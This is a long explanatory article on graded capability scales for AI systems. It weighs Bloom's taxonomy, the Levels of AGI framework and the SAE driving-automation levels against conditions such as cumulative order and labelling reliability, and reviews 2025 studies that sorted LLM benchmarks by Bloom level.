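# Levels of capability for AI systems: Bloom's taxonomy, Levels of AGI and other graded scales

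## What is a capability ladder, and what must be true for its levels to mean anything?

A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels that people use to say how capable an AI system is. Some ladders come from education. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to plan lessons and exams, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they call for, from remembering a fact up to creating something new. Other ladders compare a system with people. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system mainly by the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine at least as capable as a human at most tasks.)

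Levels are meant to show differences in ability that an average score hides. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 50 ask for a remembered fact and 50 ask for the analysis of an argument. System A gets 45 of the recall questions and 25 of the analysis questions right, while system B gets 25 and 45. Both score 70%, so the average doesn't help someone choose a system to find the weak point in a contract. If results are reported by level, with a pass mark of 40 out of 50, they show that system A passes only recall and system B passes only analysis.

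System B passes analysis but fails recall. If analysis sits above recall on the ladder, B's level is unclear. It could be placed at the analysis level because it did the supposedly harder work, or at no level because it failed the lowest one. Many of the problems a capability ladder can have arise in cases like this.

### What a test score is evidence of

An item is a single question or task in a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a system earns a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish the items and their scoring rule from the ability they stand in for, because people tend to confuse the two. For GSM8K, that ability is multi-step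 mathematical reasoning, which researchers infer from the matching answers because they can't observe it directly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If a benchmark accepts answers only in a strict format, a system that reasons well but formats badly gets a low score for reasoning. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% require specific output formats that can themselves be hard for models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. Still, anyone who builds a ladder out of existing benchmarks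 has to check that each one measures the intended ability.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts success on other tasks. A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and an unrepresentative sample predicts badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They note that language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model's AIME score would not predict its results on similar problems that use them. AIME could still be a good measure of competition mathematics even if it predicted performance on other tasks poorly.

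An ordinal scale gives an order but not the distances between levels. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may finish a tenth of a second or an hour after the winner. The step from level 2 to level 3 on a capability ladder may likewise be much larger than the step from level 1 to level 2, so an "average level of 3.4" has no clear meaning. A nominal scale doesn't even give an order, because its numbers are only names, like bus route numbers.

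### Three things a level can refer to

In Bloom's taxonomy, a level describes the test item. A question that asks for the date of a treaty is a recall question however hard people find it, so it can be classified before anyone tries to answer it.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) defines its levels by comparing a system with people. The "Competent" level, for instance, begins at the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question. A percentile only has meaning relative to a particular group, so such ladders need a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined group of people on the same items under the same conditions. The choice of group can greatly change a system's percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary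 education. Many people in that sample have never written a line of code, so a mediocre programming system would beat most of them, but the same score would be poor compared with those of working programmers.

On a threshold ladder, each level stands for a specific task that a system either can or cannot do. The AI company Anthropic included one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, taking the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Morris and colleagues say the policy identifies the dangerous capabilities that may come with each level and the containment or deployment measures the company should then take.

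The same task can rank differently depending on what a ladder measures. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers without paper is the routine application of a known procedure, which is far from the top of Bloom's taxonomy. On a ladder that compares systems with people, a system that does it reliably outperforms almost everyone. On a threshold ladder, the task counts only if the ladder includes it as a threshold. So "level 3" on one ladder has no translation into "level 3" on another, which is easy to forget because they share the word "level".

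### The driving levels, and what the copies leave out

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for operating undersea machines remotely. AI researchers most often copy a later scale, the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, issued in 2014. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

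| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who copes when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | the person | the person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | the person, with help on either steering or speed | the person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | the system steers and controls speed; the person watches the road and supervises | the person |
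| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | the system, under set conditions | the person, when the system requests it or a failure is evident |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | the system, under set conditions | the system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | the system, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | the system |

Capability ladders are appealing because they offer a shared vocabulary. SAE International says its levels of driving automation are meant, among other things, to clarify the driver's role, help answer questions of scope when officials write laws, and save time by providing a shorthand. Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as their precedent, arguing that a standard set of levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress. AI lacks such a vocabulary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that "agent" still has no standard definition,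 so researchers may evaluate quite different systems under one name. Numbered levels with written definitions could clear up that confusion. *Transparency in Language Generation (2020)* applied the driving levels to software that writes text, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance (2025)* adapted them to grade the autonomy of AI agents.

But the SAE document disclaims, in so many words, two properties that a capability ladder needs.

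SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, states that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. If a feature designed for Level 5 meets a road it cannot handle, it does not drop to Level 4. *Unsafe At Any Level (2020)*, a critique of the use of these levels in vehicle design and regulation, lists this rule among those that give drivers more vehicle states to monitor and make those states more uncertain.

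It also states that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 3. The levels record who is responsible for what, regardless of how difficult the conditions are. For example, airport shuttles that run on closed tracks with physical barriers have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more technical ability but gets the lower number.

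An AI ladder that grades autonomy can keep to this modest sense, because it also describes who is in charge. A capability ladder cannot, because its levels are supposed to be measured and ordered, and the driving levels are not a precedent for either. Even for autonomy, the driving levels have been criticized. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (2020)* calls them misleading one-dimensional thinking, and cites a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US military, which found levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan.

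### Four conditions

The levels of a capability ladder are meaningful only if they are ordered and people can reliably assign test items to them. A stated rule must also convert a system's test results into one level, and that level must support predictions about tasks on which the system has not been tested.

**Order.** The strong form of this condition is the cumulative order: whoever succeeds at one level also succeeds at every level below it. Take six levels, each of which a system either passes or fails. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible patterns of results. Only 7 fit a cumulative order: the system fails everything, or passes only the lowest level, or the lowest two, and so on up to all six. Each of the other 57 patterns has a pass somewhere above a fail. (With n levels there are 2ⁿ patterns, and n + 1 of them fit.)

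This is a demanding claim, but if the order holds, a single number gives a system's result on every level. On a six-level scale, "level 3" means that the system passes levels 1, 2 and 3 and fails levels 4, 5 and 6. If the order doesn't hold, knowing only that a system passed three levels leaves 20 possible patterns of passes and failures.

Real results are noisy, so one stray failure isn't enough reason to reject a ladder. Louis Guttman, who studied cumulative scales of this kind in the 1940s, proposed measuring fit as one minus the number of errors divided by the number of results. Suppose ten systems take a six-level test, which gives 60 results, and a researcher would have to flip six of them to make every system's pattern cumulative. The fit is 1 − 6/60, or 0.90. But a high figure is informative only if the systems differ in what they can do. If the test is so easy that nine of the ten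 systems pass every level, the tenth can add at most three errors, however disorderly its results, so the fit can't fall below 0.95.

Whether a system violates the order of the levels also depends on the pass mark. If the mark in the opening example is lowered from 40 to 25, system B passes both recall and analysis, and the violation disappears although B hasn't changed. Item difficulty can also create or remove a violation, since recalling an obscure date may be harder than spotting the flaw in a short argument.

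A ladder of percentiles on a single task is ordered by definition, because any system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. A ladder of kinds of thinking needs evidence that its levels are in the right order. So does a threshold ladder, unless each feat includes the one below it.

**Assignment.** If two competent people put the same item at different levels, the level of a system that solves it depends on who did the labelling. Raw agreement overstates how consistent labellers are because some of it is luck. Two people who pick among six levels at random will agree on about one item in six. Kappa statistics correct for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, so labellers who agree on half the items score (1/2 − 1/6) ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 0.4. A weighted kappa often suits a ladder better because it penalises near misses less than distant ones. Similar work is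 hard even for experts with a shared codebook. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of their benchmark papers reviewed twice, the mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524.

A ladder needs a rule for combining a system's results into a single level. Suppose a system passes levels 1 and 2, fails 3, passes 4 and 5, and fails 6. It is at level 5 if the rule is the highest level passed, level 2 if the rule is the last level before the first failure, and level 4 if the rule is the number of levels passed. These rules all sound sensible, and they agree when a system passes every level up to some point and fails every level above it. The choice of rule therefore matters only when results break that order. Ladders often lack such a rule. Morris and colleagues leave open what share of tasks a system must pass at a given level, though they expect it to be very high, but probably not 100%.

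Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, rather than combining them. This kind of profile suits a system that is far above people on some tasks and below them on others, but it is harder to write into a law or a headline than a single number.

People usually want to know how a system will do on future work, and a level is useful to them to the extent that it helps them predict this. A system that has already seen the solutions to a test may score well on it and then fail on new items, which is why Burnell and colleagues ask for private test sets. The natural comparison is with the plain average. Systems A and B both scored 70%. If their results by level predict which one will do better at analysing a few hundred new contracts, the levels carry information that the average lacks. If they don't, the average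 is just as good a guide, and simpler.

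## What do Bloom's six levels claim, and is their order real?

Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues set out the original six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, from Knowledge up to Evaluation, in *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956). They wanted to classify teaching goals and exam questions in a way that would save examiners work. Benjamin Bloom, who helped run the University of Chicago's examinations, hoped that universities would exchange questions instead of each writing a full set every year. Examiners therefore needed to be able to tell what another university's questions tested. Bloom enlisted measurement specialists from across the United States, who met about twice a year from 1949, according to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) by Krathwohl, a member of the 1956 group.

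Educators soon also used the levels to sort the goals of a course or the questions in an exam and count how many fell at each level. Krathwohl reports that these counts almost always showed a heavy emphasis on recall, which gave reformers a reason to move courses and tests toward the upper levels.

In 2001 Lorin Anderson, Krathwohl and six colleagues published a revised version of the taxonomy. They renamed the levels as verbs, because a teaching goal usually has a verb for the thinking and a noun for the subject matter, as in "remember the law of supply and demand". They also swapped the top two levels, putting creating above evaluating.

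| Level | 1956 name | What it covered in 1956 | 2001 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge | specific facts and terms; conventions, criteria and methods; principles and theories | Remember |
| 2 | Comprehension | translation, interpretation, extrapolation | Understand |
| 3 | Application | no subdivisions | Apply |
| 4 | Analysis | elements, relationships, organizational principles | Analyze |
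| 5 | Synthesis | producing a unique communication, a plan or a set of abstract relations | Evaluate |
| 6 | Evaluation | judging by internal evidence or by external criteria | Create |

The old Knowledge level was defined as an act, recalling, but its subdivisions described subject matter. The revisers separated the two and gave subject matter its own dimension, with four kinds of knowledge. In a lesson on electric circuits, factual knowledge includes the symbol for a resistor. Conceptual knowledge covers how such elements fit together, as in Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance). Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as measuring a resistance with a meter, and when to use that method.

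Metacognitive knowledge, added in the 2001 revision, is knowledge about thinking, including one's own. A student may know that she mixes up series and parallel circuits and does better if she draws a diagram first. Paul Pintrich, another of the revisers, counts only knowing about such strategies as metacognitive knowledge. He classes using them under the thinking processes, such as checking and planning.

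Four kinds of knowledge and six levels make a table of 24 cells, and one goal can occupy several cells and more than one level. Krathwohl, who helped write the taxonomy, gives the example of a Minnesota standard for Grade 12 that asks students to write original compositions that analyze patterns and relationships of ideas. He classes the patterns and relationships as conceptual knowledge, and he enters the standard under both Analyze and Create because students have to analyze before they can create.

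### One subject at all six levels

The revisers divided the levels into 19 processes. Richard Mayer, a psychologist who worked on the revision, defines each one and gives school questions as examples. In one, students give the formula for Ohm's law, and in another they say what happens to the current in a circuit when someone adds a second battery. One could also write questions about electric circuits for the other processes.

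| Level | Process | What the student does | A question about electric circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember: retrieve knowledge from long-term memory | Recognizing | matches something on the page with something in memory | Which of these three formulas is Ohm's law? |
| | Recalling | retrieves it without that help | Write the formula for Ohm's law. |
| Understand: work out the meaning of a text, talk or picture | Interpreting | converts information from one form to another | Draw the circuit that this sentence describes. |
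| | Exemplifying | finds an instance of a general idea | Find a parallel circuit that is not in the textbook. |
| | Classifying | decides which category something belongs to | Is this circuit series or parallel? |
| | Summarizing | states the main content briefly | Summarize the chapter in two sentences. |
| | Inferring | draws a conclusion from the information given | From these readings, how does current depend on voltage? |
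| | Comparing | finds similarities and differences | How is a circuit like water in pipes? |
| | Explaining | builds and uses a model of cause and effect | What happens to the current when you add a second battery, and why? |
| Apply: use a procedure | Executing | uses it on a familiar task | What current does a 9-volt battery drive through 3 ohms? |
| | Implementing | uses it on an unfamiliar task | Find the resistance of this unmarked component. |
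| Analyze: break material into parts and see how they relate | Differentiating | separates relevant from irrelevant parts | Cross out the numbers that this problem doesn't need. |
| | Organizing | works out how the parts fit into a structure | Sort these readings into evidence for and against the claim that this lamp obeys Ohm's law. |
| | Attributing | identifies the viewpoint or purpose behind the material | Does this article take the side of battery makers or of their customers? |
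| Evaluate: judge by criteria and standards | Checking | looks for internal inconsistency | Does this lab report's conclusion follow from its readings? |
| | Critiquing | judges against outside criteria | Does this wiring plan meet the safety rules? |
| Create: put elements together into something new | Generating | thinks of alternative hypotheses or solutions | List possible reasons why the lamp stays dark. |
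| | Planning | devises a method without carrying it out | Plan a way to find the fault. |
| | Producing | makes the product | Design a circuit in which either of two switches can turn the lamp on or off. |

Several of these definitions depend on what the student has seen before. Executing becomes implementing when the task is unfamiliar, and Mayer counts an example of a painting style as new only if neither the textbook nor the class has used it. If a teacher went through the two-switch circuit in class the day before, a student can answer the last question in the table from memory. The wording of a question therefore doesn't determine its level. Similarly, Mayer notes that writing often involves creating but can also be the routine application of a procedure.

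### What the order asserts

According to Krathwohl, the original taxonomy assumed a cumulative order, in which mastery of each level required mastery of the one below. Mayer describes three imaginary students who illustrate this order. Amy skims a chapter on circuits and can neither list the main components nor diagnose a faulty circuit. Becky memorizes the chapter, so she can list the components but not diagnose the fault. Carla reads to make sense of the chapter and can do both.

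Two abilities can combine in four patterns, and Mayer's students cover three of them. In the fourth, a person can find the fault but can't list the components. A strict cumulative order rules out this pattern, but an electrician who left school thirty years ago and remembers little of the textbook's terminology could well fit it.

The claim that a student must succeed at the lower levels first is stronger than the claim that upper-level questions are more complex or more difficult, though people can easily confuse the two. A more complex question takes more mental steps, and fewer students answer a more difficult one correctly. Upper-level questions could be both even if students didn't have to succeed at the lower levels first. Complexity and difficulty also don't always go together, since recalling an obscure date is simple but hard.

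The 2001 revision dropped the strict order. Krathwohl explains that the revisers gave much more weight to how teachers use words, and so let the levels overlap. Understand now covers so much that some of its processes are more complex than some of those under Apply. For example, he says explaining, at level 2, is more complex than executing, at level 3. Unlike the strict order, the revised one allows for a student who can divide 9 by 3 to get the current (Apply) but can't explain why a second battery increases it (Understand).

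In the revised version, Krathwohl still expects that the midpoints of the six levels would probably run from simple to complex on a scale of judged complexity. But this claim is about how people would judge the questions, not which students will pass each level, so it can't support an inference from success at one level to success at another.

The 2001 version swapped the top two levels of the 1956 version. If the order is strict, the 1956 version implies that everyone who can evaluate can also synthesize, and the 2001 version implies that everyone who can create (the new name for synthesizing) can also evaluate. Both can be true only if exactly the same people pass both levels, and then neither level is above the other. Krathwohl reports the swap without citing test results for it.

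### Tests of the order on students

Researchers can first check whether average difficulty rises with level. The dissertation *An investigation of the construct validity of a taxonomy of reading comprehension* reports that it rose systematically across the first four levels on a 74-item reading test given to 415 students, from high school to graduate school. This agrees with the taxonomy, but it can't establish a cumulative order. Suppose that 80 of 100 students pass Remember and 60 pass Analyze. The 60 may all be among the 80, as the order requires. But with the same averages, the overlap could be as small as 40, and 20 students would then have passed Analyze and failed Remember.

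Difficulty also does not always rise with each level. *Creating an Empirically Derived Bloom's Wheel*, a later paper on assessment in higher education, cites studies by Huxham and Naeraa (1980) and Kibble and Johnson (2011) in which the levels did not necessarily correspond to item difficulty.

A better test uses each student's scores at several levels. If the order is cumulative, a student's Knowledge result shouldn't help predict their Application result once their Comprehension result is known. Everyone who passes Comprehension has also passed Knowledge, so the Knowledge result is the same for all of them. Those who fail Comprehension also fail Application, which leaves nothing to predict. If Knowledge scores do improve the prediction, there is a link between Knowledge and Application that skips Comprehension, and the levels don't form a simple chain. A strong link is evidence against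 the order, but a weak one might be noise.

Kropp and Stoker did much of the early work of this sort. In 1966 they reported on tests they had built to measure the taxonomy's levels and given to high-school students. *Creating an Empirically Derived Bloom's Wheel* cites a 1971 publication of theirs for the finding that the levels did not relate to Knowledge as the hierarchy predicts.

In *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973) measured the links between levels with multiple regression, which separates the contributions of several predictors. They then repeated the analysis with general ability included. Including it matters because a student who is good at tests of every kind will score well at all six levels, which makes the levels look connected even if none depends on another. They found that a common factor, which *Creating an Empirically Derived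 Bloom's Wheel* describes as knowledge or general ability, supported performance at all six levels. This differs from a hierarchy in which Knowledge is only the bottom level and each level leads to the next.

In 1981, Hill and McGaw reanalysed earlier test results with a method that fits the whole set of links at once. Their results suggest that Knowledge may belong to a different structure from the other levels, a possibility Seddon had raised in a 1978 review. This would not be surprising, because the original Knowledge level mixed subject matter with an act of thinking. The revisers fixed this definition twenty years later, but the change doesn't by itself show that Remember fits at the bottom of a cumulative order.

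Some results support part of the order. *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data* includes a study of students in grades 6 to 8 who took a test of higher-level thinking as part of a programme for the gifted. Analysis mostly came before synthesis and evaluation, as the taxonomy predicts. But the students were a selected group, and the reported ordering covers only the upper half of the taxonomy. The study can't show whether recall comes first, or which of synthesis and evaluation is the higher level.

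Kreitzer and Madaus reviewed the research in 1994 and found mixed evidence. Textbooks can make the order seem better established. Educational Psychology Interactive's *Bloom et al.'s Taxonomy of the Cognitive Domain*, a widely available teaching page, describes the first four levels as a hierarchy that research has generally confirmed, and cites Anderson and Krathwohl. Krathwohl himself is more cautious, writing that the evidence would probably support the revised order about as well as it supported the original, which is limited support given the studies above. More recently, Fox and Golden's *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions* notes that few studies have investigated the assumptions behind such taxonomies, although teachers use them widely.

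The evidence supports a rough tendency for questions to get harder from the lower levels to the middle ones, but not a strict cumulative order. Support for the order is weakest at the two ends, where Knowledge may not belong in the sequence and the revised taxonomy swapped the top two levels.

### Does practising facts help with higher-level questions?

Many teachers conclude from the order that students should learn the facts first and do the thinking later. *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning* (Agarwal, 2011) summarizes an argument for this approach by the psychologist Daniel Willingham. He holds that practice makes facts come to mind automatically, which leaves more working memory for complex work. He excludes isolated facts, which he thinks do little for understanding. Other educators regard thinking as a natural ability that classes should exercise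 from the beginning.

Agarwal tested this with retrieval practice, in which students answer quiz questions from memory to strengthen their learning. College students read long passages, and sixth graders used chapters from their textbook. Some took quizzes on basic concepts and others on questions from the higher levels, and for some material the quizzes mixed the two. The comparison was restudying or taking no quiz. Two days later, the students took a test with both types of question.

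In the two experiments with college students, scores were highest when the quiz and the test used the same type of question. Practice on basic concepts did not improve scores on higher-level questions, nor did the reverse. In the experiment with sixth graders, mixed quizzes produced the most learning, although on higher-level questions they were only marginally better than higher-level quizzes. The main result in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* (Agarwal, 2019) is that, for both age groups, higher-level and mixed quizzes improved scores on higher-level questions, but fact quizzes did not.

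The fact quizzes did not raise the analysis scores, which is good evidence against drilling facts to prepare students for analysis. The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy* advises teachers not to hold back higher-level questions until students have a base of factual ones. Learning and the Brain's *Factual Knowledge Must (Not?) Precede Higher Order Thinking*, a blog post on the same research, presents the findings as surprising and contrary to Willingham's view.

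The experiments provide less evidence about the cumulative order. A lower level can be necessary for a higher one without being enough. Students who have just read a passage may already know the facts that an analysis question requires, in which case knowing them better makes no difference. Students who practise analysis questions also use facts, so they haven't skipped them. To contradict the strict order directly, a researcher would have to find students who pass the analysis questions but fail the questions on the facts. Average scores for each type of quiz can't show how many such students there are.

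It is also unclear where Agarwal draws the line between basic and higher-order learning. The dissertation's abstract counts Understand as a higher-order skill, but the introduction groups it with basic learning. The results are therefore better evidence about the difference between recall and the levels from Apply upward than about the step from Remember to Understand.

### The taxonomy as a shared vocabulary

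A defender of the taxonomy can reply that it is a shared vocabulary for people who write courses and exams and was never a theory of the mind, so it doesn't need what these studies test. Krathwohl's account of Bloom's aims gives this view a good deal of support. Bloom wanted a common language about learning goals that would work across subjects and school grades. He also wanted educators to be able to check whether a course's goals, activities and tests matched, and to see what the course left out.

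The revisers chose their terms with those users in mind. The 1956 group had rejected "understand" because teachers who want students to "really" understand something may mean anything from Comprehension to Synthesis. The revisers adopted the word anyway because teachers use it so often. They left out "critical thinking" and "problem solving", which teachers also use, because common usage didn't tie either term to a single level. These are sensible reasons for choosing a vocabulary, but they aren't evidence about how thinking works.

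The taxonomy can be a useful vocabulary even if its order is wrong. Krathwohl describes a teacher whose unit on colonial history had four goals: remembering the details of certain British laws, explaining their consequences, writing a persuasive editorial and editing it. When he enters these in the 24-cell table, the rows for procedural and metacognitive knowledge stay empty. The teacher might then decide to teach a procedure for editing, or to have students learn which errors they tend to make. She can do this without believing that everyone who can edit an editorial can also recall the details of the Stamp Act.

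The defence that the taxonomy is only a vocabulary is less convincing as history. The 1956 taxonomy arranged its six levels from simple to complex and assumed that each level required the one below. That is a claim about learners, and evidence can count against it. The later revision had to relax this claim before it could treat the levels as just a vocabulary.

Treating the taxonomy only as a shared vocabulary limits what it can show about a student's ability. An examiner can report that a student answered 30 of 40 Analyze questions correctly. Saying that the student has "reached level 4" also implies success at Remember, Understand and Apply, which the examiner can know only by testing those levels too. Even the score of 30 out of 40 isn't yet a measure of analytical ability. The student may have done well through general ability, which Madaus and his colleagues had to separate from the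 levels, or may have remembered the answers to similar questions. A level's name describes the thinking that an examiner expects a question to require, so the examiner needs other evidence that the student did that thinking.

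## Can a test question be assigned to one of Bloom's levels?

Reporting an AI system's results by Bloom level requires test questions labelled by level. Researchers can write new questions for each level, as some have done, or label existing benchmarks, as two studies did in 2025. In both studies, labellers usually came within one level of each other. Exact matches were much rarer in the study that published its labels, and the two studies had different results for which levels the benchmarks cover.

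### Labels for 43 tasks

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, chose benchmarks that AI companies had reported when they released models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Some of these benchmarks are collections of smaller tests. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, has 27 parts, ranging from sorting words alphabetically to spotting sarcasm. Huber and Niklaus counted each part as a task and each undivided benchmark as one task, which gave them 43 tasks: 27 from BIG-Bench Hard, nine from the exam collection AGIEval, and seven whole benchmarks, including GSM8K. Each task is a group of similar items that share one label.

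Two people who knew computer science but had no training in education labelled the tasks independently, using the revised taxonomy. They then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label for each task. Most of the disagreements were about reading-comprehension tasks that also call for some reasoning. They put 1 task at Remember, 11 at Understand, 15 at Apply, 16 at Analyze and none at Evaluate or Create. For the type of knowledge, they chose factual for 9 tasks, conceptual for 20, procedural for 14 and metacognitive for none.

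Huber and Niklaus conclude that the usual benchmarks don't test the top levels of the taxonomy and hardly test the bottom ones. They suggest using fact-checking to test Evaluate. Create is harder to test, because a piece of writing or advice has no maximum score. Researchers can measure whether readers prefer one model's advice to another's, but not how close either comes to the best possible advice.

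The only Remember task is object counting. A typical item lists a head of broccoli, four garlics, a yam and several other foods, and asks how many vegetables there are. The solver has to know which foods are vegetables, but mostly has to read the list and add up. Huber and Niklaus themselves call it a simple reading-comprehension task, which would put it at Understand. They give a question about the capital of a country as an example of Remember. That would be a much clearer case, but none of the 43 tasks is of that kind.

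They also had Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B label the same tasks. Each model received short definitions of the six levels, with example verbs, and labelled 20 items from each task. The most common label became the label for the task. All four models put object counting at Remember, as the people had. Every labeller chose this label, which is probably wrong, so agreement alone can't establish that a label is correct.

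The labellers disagreed on other tasks, including these:

| Task | People | Claude 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a paragraph (DROP) | Understand | Remember | Remember | Remember | Remember |
| Say what colour an object is, given a description of the scene | Apply | Remember | Remember | Remember | Remember |
| Answer grade-school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Understand | Analyze | Analyze | Analyze | Analyze |
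| Work out whether a logical expression is true | Apply | Analyze | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | Analyze | Evaluate | Evaluate | Analyze | Evaluate |
| Follow three objects through a series of swaps | Apply | Create | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Write a computer function from a description (HumanEval) | Apply | Apply | Apply | Create | Apply |

On five of the 43 tasks, including the first three in the table, all four models assigned the same level and the people assigned a different one. Each model also put at least one task at Evaluate or Create, and GPT-4 put six at Evaluate. So the finding that these benchmarks contain nothing above Analyze depends on whose labels are used.

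Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Huber and Niklaus gave the models a list of verbs that has "interpret" under Apply, although the revised taxonomy puts it under Understand. The list also has "select" under both Understand and Evaluate. The two human labelers put one collection of mathematics problems at Apply and another, which Huber and Niklaus describe as challenging, at Analyze. They may have chosen the higher level because the problems were harder, although difficulty isn't supposed to determine the level.

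### How closely did the labellers agree?

Huber and Niklaus measured agreement with a weighted kappa. It adds up the penalties for all the disagreements and compares the total with the one that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

In the published labels, GPT-4 chose the same level as the people on 28 of the 43 tasks, missed by one level on 11 and by two levels on 4. If the penalty is the square of the distance, a miss of one level counts as 1 and a miss of two levels counts as 4, so the total is 11 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 27. Randomly shuffling each labeller's 43 labels among the tasks gives the total penalty expected by chance, which averages about 86. Kappa is therefore 1 − 27/86 = 0.69, the figure Huber and Niklaus report.

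Kappa depends heavily on how misses are penalized. The same labels give 0.69 when the penalty is the squared distance between levels, 0.60 when it is the plain distance, and 0.53 when every miss is penalized equally. Squaring penalizes near misses lightly compared with distant ones, so the 0.69 mainly reflects that GPT-4 never missed by more than two levels.

The four models each matched the human label exactly on only 27 to 32 of the 43 tasks (63% to 74%), and the kappa between human and model labels averaged about 0.63. Huber and Niklaus take the kappa as a sign that the labels are highly reliable and that the taxonomy suits benchmark tasks. It does show that people and models sort tasks in roughly the same order, but someone who wants to know whether a benchmark tests Apply or Analyze needs the exact label.

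The average kappa between human and model labels for the type of knowledge was only about 0.30. GPT-4 labelled six tasks as metacognitive knowledge, while the two people gave no task that label, reasoning that a solver can do them all without reflecting on its own thinking. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the models are bad at this kind of labelling, but the categories themselves could also be unclear. Knowing how well the two people agreed before their discussion would help to separate these explanations. Huber and Niklaus don't publish that figure for the type of knowledge or for the six levels.

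Huber and Niklaus also tried a smaller model trained specifically for labelling. Its training data was 21,380 learning objectives (statements of what students should be able to do after a course), each labelled with a Bloom level. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on objectives it hadn't seen. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) On the 43 benchmark tasks, its kappa with any other labeller was at most 0.04, and the researchers dropped it.

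They attribute this failure to the difference between an abstract objective and a specific task. An objective often contains a verb, such as "explain" or "design", that indicates its level, whereas a word problem about babysitting wages doesn't. A classifier can therefore do very well on objectives without having learned to tell what thinking a question requires. More training on exam questions might help, but labelled ones are scarce. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, had only 600 labelled sentences, and found that simpler methods worked better than complex neural networks with so little data.

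### What the labels do to the scores

Huber and Niklaus then used the human labels to average several models' scores at each level. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date.

| Model | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

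Huber and Niklaus read these scores as evidence that models generally do better at the lower levels. GPT-4 and Llama 3 do score lowest on Analyze, but all three models score higher on Apply than on Understand, and Claude 3 Haiku scores lowest on Remember. Claude's Remember score comes entirely from object counting, where the model sometimes counted fruit that wasn't on the list.

Different labels would also change the scores, even if the models' answers stayed the same. Falcon-40B, an older open model, answered 50% of the object-counting items correctly, so its Remember score is 0.50. GPT-4 also labelled three other tasks Remember: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a table of penguins, and saying what colour an object is. Huber and Niklaus give no score for Falcon-40B on the paragraph questions, but it got 18% on the penguins and 23% on the colours. With GPT-4's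 labels, Falcon-40B's Remember score would be 0.30.

### A quarter of a million items

Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, labelled individual items instead of whole tasks. They took about 247,000 items from 23 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, professional exams, general knowledge and common sense. That was too many for people to label, so they used a language model called CompassJudger. They gave it definitions of the six levels and the four types of knowledge, and told it to reason about each item before choosing one level and one type.

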